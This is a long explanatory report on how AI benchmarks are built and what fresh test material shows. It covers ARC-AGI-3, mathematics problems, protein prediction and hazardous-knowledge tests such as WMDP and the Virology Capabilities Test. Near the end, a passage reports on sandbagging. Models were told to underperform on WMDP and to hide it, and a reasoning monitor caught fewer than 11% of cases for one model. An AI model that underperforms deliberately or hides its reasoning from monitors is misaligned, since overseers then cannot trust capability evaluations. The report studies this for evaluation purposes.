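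*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns any collection of documents into a test. Several models write questions and answers, and quote the passages that support them. The program then checks the quotations against the document and removes near-duplicate questions. For less than $15, the team made new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Eight models ranked in the same order on the new versions as on the originals.

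That result is weak evidence about fresh material, because the team wrote these questions from Wikipedia pages, which the models had very probably trained on. For a fresh test, Shashidhar and colleagues collected 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025. Twenty people checked 2,000 questions that models had written from part of this collection, and judged about 85% valid. The models whose questions were most often valid did not always write the most varied ones. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of valid questions, 96%, but its questions tended to be routine.

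With an error rate of 15%, a perfect model would score only about 89% on a test with four options per question if the official answers to the faulty questions were no better than random. Models scored lower on the new MMLU questions than on the originals. Shashidhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the new questions are harder, but faulty questions could explain part of the difference.

Computer science students who checked OKBench found 92% of 200 questions clear, and all of the 100 answers they checked matched the article. But checking by hand removes most of the saving. NoCha's checkers earned an average of about $1.88 per claim. At that rate, a full check of one day's OKBench questions would cost about $4,400, roughly a thousand times as much as making them.

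The test also depends on the models that write it. GPT-4.1 is likely to miss some of its own mistakes when it reviews questions it wrote. It might also have an advantage if it later takes the test, because it would tend to read ambiguous questions as it intended them. Using models from several companies, as Shashidhar and colleagues do, reduces both problems, although models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

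### Could mathematics run out of good problems?

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They object to AI companies using mathematical problems as benchmarks, which they consider harmful to mathematics and mathematicians. The letter came out three days after OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. Within a week the letter had over 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

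The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of a new idea, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually teach. If companies rush out large numbers of solutions, nobody has time to pick out the new methods or credit earlier work. The medallists call students and ideas the profession's most precious resources, and warn that mass-producing solutions "could destroy fertile ground".

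Terence Tao, one of the letter's signatories, wrote that good open problems are being "mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce. This argument isn't in the letter but in a separate comment that Willison (2026) quoted two days before it. Tao added that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves.

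Tao's worry seems reasonable for the best problems, which are hard but still approachable and can take mathematicians years to find. The overall supply may not be shrinking, though, because a solution often suggests new questions. The worry also applies much more to some tests than to others. Once a model solves one of the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's set, neither mathematicians nor testers can use it as an open problem again. The contributor of a First Proof problem already has the solution and the idea behind it, so the test uses up very little. But if mathematicians become more secretive, fewer may be willing to give First Proof their unpublished results.

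The companies' public responses have been fairly general. Dan Roberts, a research leader at OpenAI, acknowledged that rapid progress in mathematics would be disruptive and said the company wanted more exchange with mathematicians, according to 澎湃新闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, responded more directly, speaking for himself. He thinks the objections "will not age well" because mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before and they already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb.

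On 29 September, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence advised the leading AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models that outsiders can't use. It also asked them to publish the prompts, computing costs and failures along with any results (吕, 2026, *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI*). A week later, OpenAI released results on 372 problems from an internal model and said it had taken the advice into account. The Association for Human Mathematics, a new group critical of the AI companies, replied that OpenAI had ignored the advice's central point (*AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents*, 2026).

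OpenAI changed its approach somewhat for its next release, on 26 October. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to study the new results.

### Who pays

Some of the work of grading falls on people who never agreed to run a test. Mathematicians at the California Institute of Technology complained in an open letter that companies announce solutions and leave mathematicians to verify, correct or refute them without pay or credit, 澎湃新闻 reports.

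If AI companies do all the testing themselves, outsiders have little reason to trust the results. Daniel Spielman, a Yale professor and one of First Proof's founders, says in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that people at AI companies write almost all the papers about using language models, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement". Paying an outside group doesn't fully solve this problem. *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* recounts that Epoch AI had to apologise for not initially disclosing that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

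First Proof also takes money from companies whose models it tests. Anthropic and OpenAI donated to the October round, alongside the US defence research agency DARPA, Google.org and two private funds. First Proof says the two companies' donations came without restrictions, and that it used them only for scientific and outreach work. In June, it also ruled out using company donations to pay its editors or directors. The referees don't know which system wrote which solution, so a donor would find it hard to buy a better grade. But a donor can decide which tests to support and when to stop. In September, for example, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology after mathematicians there criticised the event.

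A university group can afford to make a test like NoCha, and almost anyone can afford OKBench. At Heiner's prices, 1,000 new coding tasks would cost $15 million, which only AI developers, governments and a few large foundations could afford, so independent testing is likely to be scarcest for coding. A developer that had paid that much would also be tempted to train on the tasks.

Developers could instead pay equal shares into a fund controlled by an outside group. The group would test all their models on the same day and keep the questions secret until then. Ten developers would each pay $16,000 for the hypothetical test above.

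## Does success on fresh material show understanding?

A new question can have a familiar structure. If a model solves a mathematics problem written yesterday, it can't have recalled the answer, but it may have recalled a method that has been in textbooks for fifty years. This is how Ben, the pupil who drilled on past papers, does well on a new one.

The usual reply is that human experts also adapt known methods. A doctor rarely invents a method of diagnosis for a new patient, and most mathematics papers adapt techniques from earlier ones. If adapting a known method ruled out understanding, few professionals would understand their own work. Adapting a method still requires recognizing which one fits the new case and carrying it through.

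This reply seems right, but it leaves open how far a model can extend a method. The systems that solved First Proof's Problem 2 stayed close to a published argument, so their success is little evidence of what they would do without one. People also disagree about how much a model's need for practice should count against it. A person who learns a technique quickly and a model that needs extensive practice may do equally well on familiar questions but very differently on unfamiliar ones.

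### A machine with every reply on tape

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that good answers alone can't prove intelligence, however many questions a judge asks. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations lasting up to an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers write out every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by imagining how a particular person would reply. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each reply, looking for conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

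The machine would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of all its clever remarks. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and uses each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Block also considers something like a fresh test, in which a judge asks about the latest events in the Middle East, which the programmers could not have known about. He replies that an intelligent person may not know the news either, so the machine could imitate someone who has spent 25 years on a desert island. The judge could rule out that excuse by typing in a new short story and asking why the sister lied, but the tape would already contain a reply, because it covers everything a person could type in an hour.

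No real model could work like this. Block takes an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences then has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, more than the number of particles in the universe. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, too few to store a yes-or-no answer to even 2% of the possible opening sentences. So if a model reliably answers questions about new material, it must work out the answers from something much more compact than a list of replies.

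This does not refute Block. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to defeat a definition. He also suggested a smaller machine that combines some stored conversations with a bag of tricks and does only as well as most people would. That machine is closer to what people fear about language models. A drilled model doesn't need stored answers if it has many shallow methods, and fresh questions in a familiar style would not reveal that it relies on them.

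In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block did not think that training counts against a machine. A person's intelligence is no less their own because their parents helped to produce it, and he would say the same of a machine that had learned general ways of solving problems.

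Psychologists who study animals already work from something like Block's view. According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), they interpret a success by considering the animal's evolutionary history, earlier training and familiarity with the apparatus, and then try to rule out other ways it could have solved the task. Checking whether a question is newer than a model's training cutoff is a similar precaution. Nwadike and colleagues would go further and grade the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. They want each step to be valid and the reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer. Testers can check the steps by reading them, but the second requirement is much harder to check, because a model can write a good argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

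### The debate over language models

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) set out both sides of the dispute. They cite a survey of 480 language researchers in which 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

Those who agreed could point to high scores on tests of reading and reasoning, and to steady improvement as models grew. Some also argued that a word gets much of its meaning from its relations to other words, which a model can learn from text. The sceptics answered that a model can learn the form of language from text but not its meaning. A model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle. No test score, even on fresh material, could settle that objection, because a model that answered every question correctly would still lack that experience.

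Another objection, which testers can investigate, is that a model may succeed by using shortcuts. One older test gave a model an argument and asked which of two statements fitted it. For example, the argument might be that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, a 2018 language model, did nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer, and when they removed this clue, BERT did no better than guessing.

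BERT could use this clue without having seen the test questions. If the same people had written another thousand questions in the same way, those would have contained the clue too, and BERT would probably have done well on them.

Mitchell and Krakauer end by asking whether it is a mistake to apply the word "understand" to such systems, whether the systems form concepts like those people use, and, if not, whether enormous sets of correlations could work as well or better. Fresh tests mainly help with the last question, because they show what a system can do and where it fails. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer never define understanding, and proposes testing it through a chosen set of questions, answers and explanations. Such a test is less satisfying than a theory of understanding, but it makes people specify what a model has to do.

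### Practice that looks like progress

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much practice at a type of question can add to a score by testing 56 models on GSM8K and MMLU. Models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing. The team then gave every model the same extra practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from chance.

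Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the original lead on MMLU. The team also used ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, where testers usually check which possible answer a model gives the highest probability. The newer models had no clear lead in that format. They pulled ahead when the team presented the same questions with lettered options, as MMLU does, so they had apparently become better at taking multiple-choice tests.

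Some of the older models had scored no better than random guessing, then made double-digit gains after practice that needed very little computing compared with their original training. They probably had much of the relevant knowledge already and did badly because the format was unfamiliar. If so, their original scores understated what they knew, and the newer models' extra points were not necessarily worthless. The study covers models with up to 70 billion weights from before the rise of reasoning models, so it does not show how much of the progress since then comes from practice.

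### Changing the rules

Another way to test how far a model can stretch a method is to change one rule of a familiar task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, which has no digit for nine. A person who understands carrying can work this out, if slowly. GPT-4 and other models of the time generally did better than chance on the altered tasks but much worse than on the ordinary ones. They also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. That is what one would expect if practice mattered more than a general grasp of number bases.

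Later researchers disagreed about the cause of such failures. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as they had with the normal alphabet, while the models did worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzles also required counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models were bad at. They reported that GPT-4 matched people once it could run code to do the counting. Changing a rule can therefore make a task harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. All of these results come from models from 2023 and 2024.

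*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, raises a more basic problem with giving models human exams, which is that models may fail in ways no student would. An exam can be short because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. A student who can define a rhyme scheme can usually also recognise one, so the examiner need not check everything. GPT-4o, by contrast, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a missing line with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said, when asked, that the word didn't rhyme. Across 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, the models gave a correct definition about 94% of the time, but often failed to identify, write or edit examples of the same concept.

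If this is right, writing a new exam would not help, because the fault lies in what examiners infer from a right answer. But there are two good objections. People can also define a sonnet without being able to write one, so the models' gap needs to be compared with that of people on the same tasks. And most of the models tested were the kind that answer without working through the problem first. The paper is therefore better evidence that tests should ask for uses as well as definitions than it is evidence of what models of late 2026 understand.

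### Games that nobody has played

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, tries to build structural novelty into its tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games that an in-house studio made for the purpose. Each shows a grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge should help very little.

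To check that the games were different enough from one another, the designers compared the lengths of computer programs that could solve them. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions took 400 and 600 lines, a joint solution of 500 lines or fewer would suggest that the games were too similar. This is a sensible measure of how much the games differ from one another, but not of how much they differ from a model's training data, although the designers also tried to avoid resemblances to existing games.

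The foundation had already seen signs that models were drilled for its earlier tests, which used puzzles with coloured squares. Models receive these puzzles as grids of numbers. When Google's Gemini 3 worked on one, its reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours ("Green (3)"), although the prompt didn't explain which number stood for which colour. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. For the new test, it published only 25 games, which are easier than the 110 private ones and share few of their mechanics.

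The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level,

level score = (human's actions / model's actions)²

up to a cap, where the human figure comes from members of the public who finished the level on their first try. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. At launch in March 2026, no leading model scored more than 0.5%, which is less than it would get by finishing just the first level of every game as efficiently as a person.

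| Model, 2026 | Standard set-up | With reasoning carried over between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The later figures, from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, are for the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation says that people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

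In January, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argued that models reason well only where their knowledge is broad. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* similarly described models as limited to the kinds of task they had trained on. Half a year later, models were beating people at games without being told the rules. Either the models had become much better at handling new situations, or their developers had trained them on so many similar games that these were no longer new.

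ARC Prize's observations suggest that the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a set of logical rules, invented a shorthand to track the state of play, and used both to plan its moves. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had earlier translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. This looks very much like working from the material given. Developers may also have generated thousands of practice games, and outsiders can't check. But a model that had practised on them would still have to work out the rules of a private game, which is what the test is meant to measure.

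It is less clear how much this skill matters outside games. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the second of the coloured-square tests. A model that small could store very little information about anything else. So a system can solve new puzzles of a particular kind without much general understanding, though the leading models have shown broad ability elsewhere. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. Its scores will be most informative in the first few weeks, before anyone has had time to practise.

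### When the set-up causes the failure

Low scores can also be misleading. In the table, GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on the same games when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what went wrong for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting the oldest moves. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

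A person who forgot their plan after every move would also play chess badly, even if they understood the rules. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but Chollet largely accepted its argument. According to The Decoder, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, nobody developed them for this test, and testers report both the settings and the cost.

When a harness is written for particular games, its author may have supplied the understanding. Researchers built one after studying three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The first result shows that the model could see the grid and use the controls, so its earlier failure wasn't caused by trouble with either. But some of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to the people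 who wrote the strategy, a problem similar to the one Block raised.

Testers can often find out why a model failed by reading its logs. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, step by step. Testers can then distinguish a model that misread the rules from one that understood them and then lost track, even if both scored zero.

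### Proteins, where testers can measure the distance

Nobody can say exactly how far a new question is from a language model's training data, because the data is usually secret and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two ideas. The comparison is much easier for programs that predict protein structure, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape. These programs learn from a public database where biologists have deposited the shapes they discover for decades, so researchers can look up the training examples and measure how closely a new shape resembles them.

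Since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested predictions of protein shapes on fresh material. Every two years, it asks laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have found, or are about to find, but not published. Teams submit predictions from the chemical sequence alone, and independent assessors compare them with the real shapes. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. CASP also sorts proteins by whether a similar shape is already known, and in the hardest category AlphaFold 2 still had a median of 87.0. It could not have copied those shapes from a close relative in the database, so this is good evidence that it had learned something general about how proteins fold.

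Later programs also predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, sits in a protein. For a benchmark called *Runs N' Poses* (2025), Peter Škrinjar and colleagues collected 2,600 protein-molecule pairs that became public after the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3 and several similar programs. They compared each pair with the most similar example in the training data, looking at the shape of the protein's pocket and the position of the molecule in it. The programs did well on pairs that resembled something in the training data and much worse on pairs that did not.

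All 2,600 pairs were fresh, so an ordinary test would have averaged them into one score and hidden this pattern. That score would mostly have reflected how many of the new pairs happened to resemble old ones, and it could have badly misled a chemist working on an unusual protein. Unusual pairs may also be harder for other reasons, so some of the fall may not be due to a lack of similar examples. A method that does not learn from the database, such as one based on physics, could serve as a comparison.

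Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that systems like AlphaFold may have a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. If so, it seems to extend much further in protein folding than in drug binding, and knowing this is more useful than knowing whether the word "understanding" applies.

### A model that stops in 1911

Researchers can also create a test on fresh material by training a model only on what was known before a chosen date, then asking it about later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, as The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* reported in October 2026. Everything discovered after 1911 would be new to the model, so testers would have a century of questions with known answers and wouldn't need to pay anyone to write them.

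Small models of this kind already exist. In late 2025, researchers in Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-weight models they made mainly for studying the past. Each model is trained on historical text that ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946. The training text was about 80 billion tokens, whereas large modern models train on trillions.

The shortage of text is the main difficulty. If a 1911 model failed to find general relativity, the most likely reason would be that it was trained on too little text to become good at physics of any kind. Later knowledge can also leak into the training data. A scanned book from 1905 may have a preface from 1960, and developers who use a modern model to write the practice conversations could pass on modern ideas. The testers also know the answer, and they would give away a large part of it by asking whether gravity might be a matter of geometry.

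If a model succeeded anyway, the objection that it had only combined existing work wouldn't be enough to deny that it understood physics, because Einstein started from the same work. By 1911 he had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and the mathematics of curved spaces was over fifty years old. It still took him until 1915 to put them together.

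## When does recall matter to a claim of danger?

Finding that a model relies on recall weakens some claims that it is dangerous, but not others. A model that could only repeat its training data would never derive general relativity, but it might still tell somebody how to make a poison.

### Three kinds of claim

The simplest claim is that a model can pass on hazardous knowledge. Recall is enough for that, because someone who gets correct instructions from a chatbot has them whether the model memorised them or worked them out. The claim can therefore hold even if the information was in the training data. It is still a problem if the test questions were in the training data, because a model may have memorised that the answer to one of them is C and be unable to explain the subject. Testers should therefore ask for the same knowledge in other words.

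A stronger claim is that a model can solve hazardous problems that nobody has written up, such as working out why a particular experiment failed. Recall is not enough for this, so a high score on published problems is poor evidence for the claim. Hacking tests have the same weakness when they use software flaws that are already public.

Developers often want to claim the opposite, that a model cannot do a harmful task. To support that claim, they need a test in which the model tried, had suitable tools and enough time, and still failed.

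The companies' own risk thresholds are divided in a similar way. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes two levels. CB-1 is significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 is the ability to replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats the model as having the first ability but not the second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the labels "High" and "Critical" for roughly the same two levels.

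Helping someone make a known weapon still takes more than recall. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning to work in a laboratory, especially troubleshooting, and a failed experiment is usually a slightly new problem.

### How far a result should change your mind

Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance (an invented number) that a model can solve new problems in some hazardous field. They can use a contaminated test or a fresh one.

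| | Contaminated test | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if the model has the ability | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a pass if it does not | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the ability after a pass | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the ability after a failure | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last two rows come from Bayes' theorem. For a pass on the fresh test,

probability of the ability = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.87

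For a pass on the contaminated test, the same calculation gives 0.27 / 0.62, or 0.44. A failure lowers the probability to about 0.08 on either test (0.03 / 0.38 on the contaminated test and 0.06 / 0.725 on the fresh one). Using fresh material therefore makes a pass much stronger evidence but barely changes the effect of a failure.

The two failure figures are close because recall makes failures rarer in the same proportion for models with and without the ability. Suppose memory turns 47% of failures into passes for both kinds of model. The fresh test's pass rates of 0.8 and 0.05 then rise to about 0.9 and 0.5, the rates on the contaminated test. A failure is therefore as informative on the contaminated test as on the fresh one. A model that fails even with some of the answers in its memory probably lacks the ability.

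The final probability also depends on the testers' starting belief. If they had begun at 5% instead of 30%, a pass on the fresh test would have raised the probability only to 46%.

### When a failure is not clean

The example assumes that the model tries its best and that the testers know how to bring out its full ability. Suppose instead that in 40% of tests any model, with or without the ability, refuses, holds back or gets a prompt too poor to work with, and so fails. A pass on the fresh test still raises the probability to 0.87, but a failure now lowers it only to 0.19 on the fresh test and 0.22 on the contaminated one, and new questions can't fix this.

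Refusals are the most common cause in biology, because developers train models not to answer dangerous questions. Many testers therefore use a "helpful-only" version, which has not had that training. Anthropic used one for several of its biology tests, though it still occasionally refused.

A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly every case with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. This shows that testers might not notice deliberate underperformance, though not that either model would hold back on its own, since both were following instructions. OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch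 a model that tried to underperform.

Weak prompting or a small budget can have the same effect without any intent. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1, examines a task in which people and the model worked with RNA sequences. People had two to three hours, and the model had a million tokens, which would cost about $50. The review estimates that people had two to ten times the model's resources. It recommends showing how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the failure doesn't clearly show that the model lacks the ability.

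The review nevertheless agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace world-leading specialists. Its greater concern is that this conclusion depends on perhaps fewer than ten experts and that no outside group checked it. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. With so much disagreement, three other experts could have given very different ratings.

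As models improve, it has become harder to claim that they can't do dangerous tasks. Anthropic explains in a post by its Frontier Red Team that it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Neither statement shows that the model can do the harmful task. Adding safeguards is still reasonable, since the harm could be enormous and the evidence no longer rules it out.

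### WMDP and what it measures

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not dangerous itself, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost over $200,000 to make. Later versions are smaller, and the counts in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) add up to about 3,670.

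Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows. The same asymmetry appears in the invented example, where publishing the questions made a pass less meaningful but had little effect on the meaning of a failure.

The passes are also weaker evidence because some questions can be guessed from the answer options. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer would get 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of about 1,270.

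Researchers now use WMDP mainly to test unlearning, meaning methods for removing knowledge from a trained model. *Distinguishable Deletion*, for example, checks that scores fall on WMDP but not on general questions. The public set suits this purpose fairly well because researchers compare the same model before and after unlearning.

### Removing the knowledge from the training data

O'Brien and colleagues controlled what the models could recall. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents.

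The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On a version of WMDP's biology questions that didn't show the options together, the filtered models scored no better than chance. To imitate someone trying to restore the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted relearning it much better than models protected by other methods.

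But the filter didn't stop models from using the information when somebody supplied it. The team made 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models had lost the stored facts, but they did well when they could read the abstract.

Failing a closed-book test of hazardous knowledge is good evidence that a model lacks that knowledge, but weak evidence that it couldn't help someone who has the papers or gives it a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a person could search without the model, so the model may add little. This is true for finding a document but less convincing for understanding one, since a novice may need it explained.

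One failed experiment also shows that these scores track knowledge only loosely. O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing deliberately false biology, expecting the scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. The team suspects that exposure to the subject's vocabulary helped the models guess.

All these models were small, and the team stopped training the unfiltered one when it reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, which a filter could not remove without making the model useless to biologists.

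### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work than WMDP is. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, has kept the questions unpublished. People who have or are studying for doctorates in virology wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model has to pick out all the true statements and no others.

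Guessing is nearly useless because four statements allow 16 possible selections, and ten allow 1,024. SecureBio also tested 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%.

That gap looks bigger than it is because one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, the average expert would judge about 78% of statements correctly and Astra about 91%. Astra would still be well ahead, but the expert's score would no longer suggest ignorance.

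SecureBio has also made a second version of the test. In its own runs, Astra scored 57.8% on the first and 57.7% on the second. If the two versions are equally hard and the second is newer, the similar scores are some reassurance that the first has not leaked. But scores in different reports may not be comparable. OpenAI uses 322 questions, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the full test as 279 questions and reports results only for those without images.

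The same report describes the VCT as a measure of practical virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. So a high score supports the claim that a model can help with unpublished laboratory problems, but it doesn't show that the person asking could act on the answer.

### Questions from scientists' own laboratories

OpenAI used the VCT and three other tests to decide whether Astra could give a novice meaningful help. It set the warning threshold for each test at a strong expert result. In the table, Astra's first score counts refusals as wrong answers and its second counts them as right.

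| Test | Source of the questions | Expert line | Astra, refusals wrong | Astra, refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Unpublished, written by virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Errors added to published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | Unpublished, written for OpenAI | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Scientists' own unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

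For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used themselves. They had to significantly change several steps of any procedure they had adapted from a publication. They then introduced realistic mistakes, described what would go wrong, and asked for the cause. The test has 156 questions based on 52 procedures.

Astra beat the expert line on the unpublished procedures but not on the published ones. If its scores came from recall, one would expect the opposite. The comparison is rough because different experts took the two tests, and they may have known the published procedures well, which would have raised that line. Even so, Astra's result on TroubleshootingBench would be hard to explain by contamination.

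The tacit-knowledge test shows how much a score can depend on how refusals are counted. The test has only 60 questions, and Astra's two scores correspond to 38 and 54 right answers, so OpenAI gave it credit for 16 questions it had not properly answered. Without those 16 questions, its score would be 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the line.

Counting refusals as successes is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, but it means the adjusted score can rise just because the developer has trained the model to refuse more. A model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI says Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and warns against reading the jumps in score as jumps in ability. It is also thinking of retiring the last two tests because models may have saturated them.

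OpenAI used mostly unpublished laboratory measurements to test for new designs rather than known threats. One test uses a set of changes to a well-studied human protein. The model is given the effects of about half of the changes on the protein's function and has to predict the effects of the rest. OpenAI kept the best-known changes out of the half to be predicted. Astra scored 0.40, below the warning line of 0.60 (a perfect score is 1). It scored below the warning line on all four tests of this kind.

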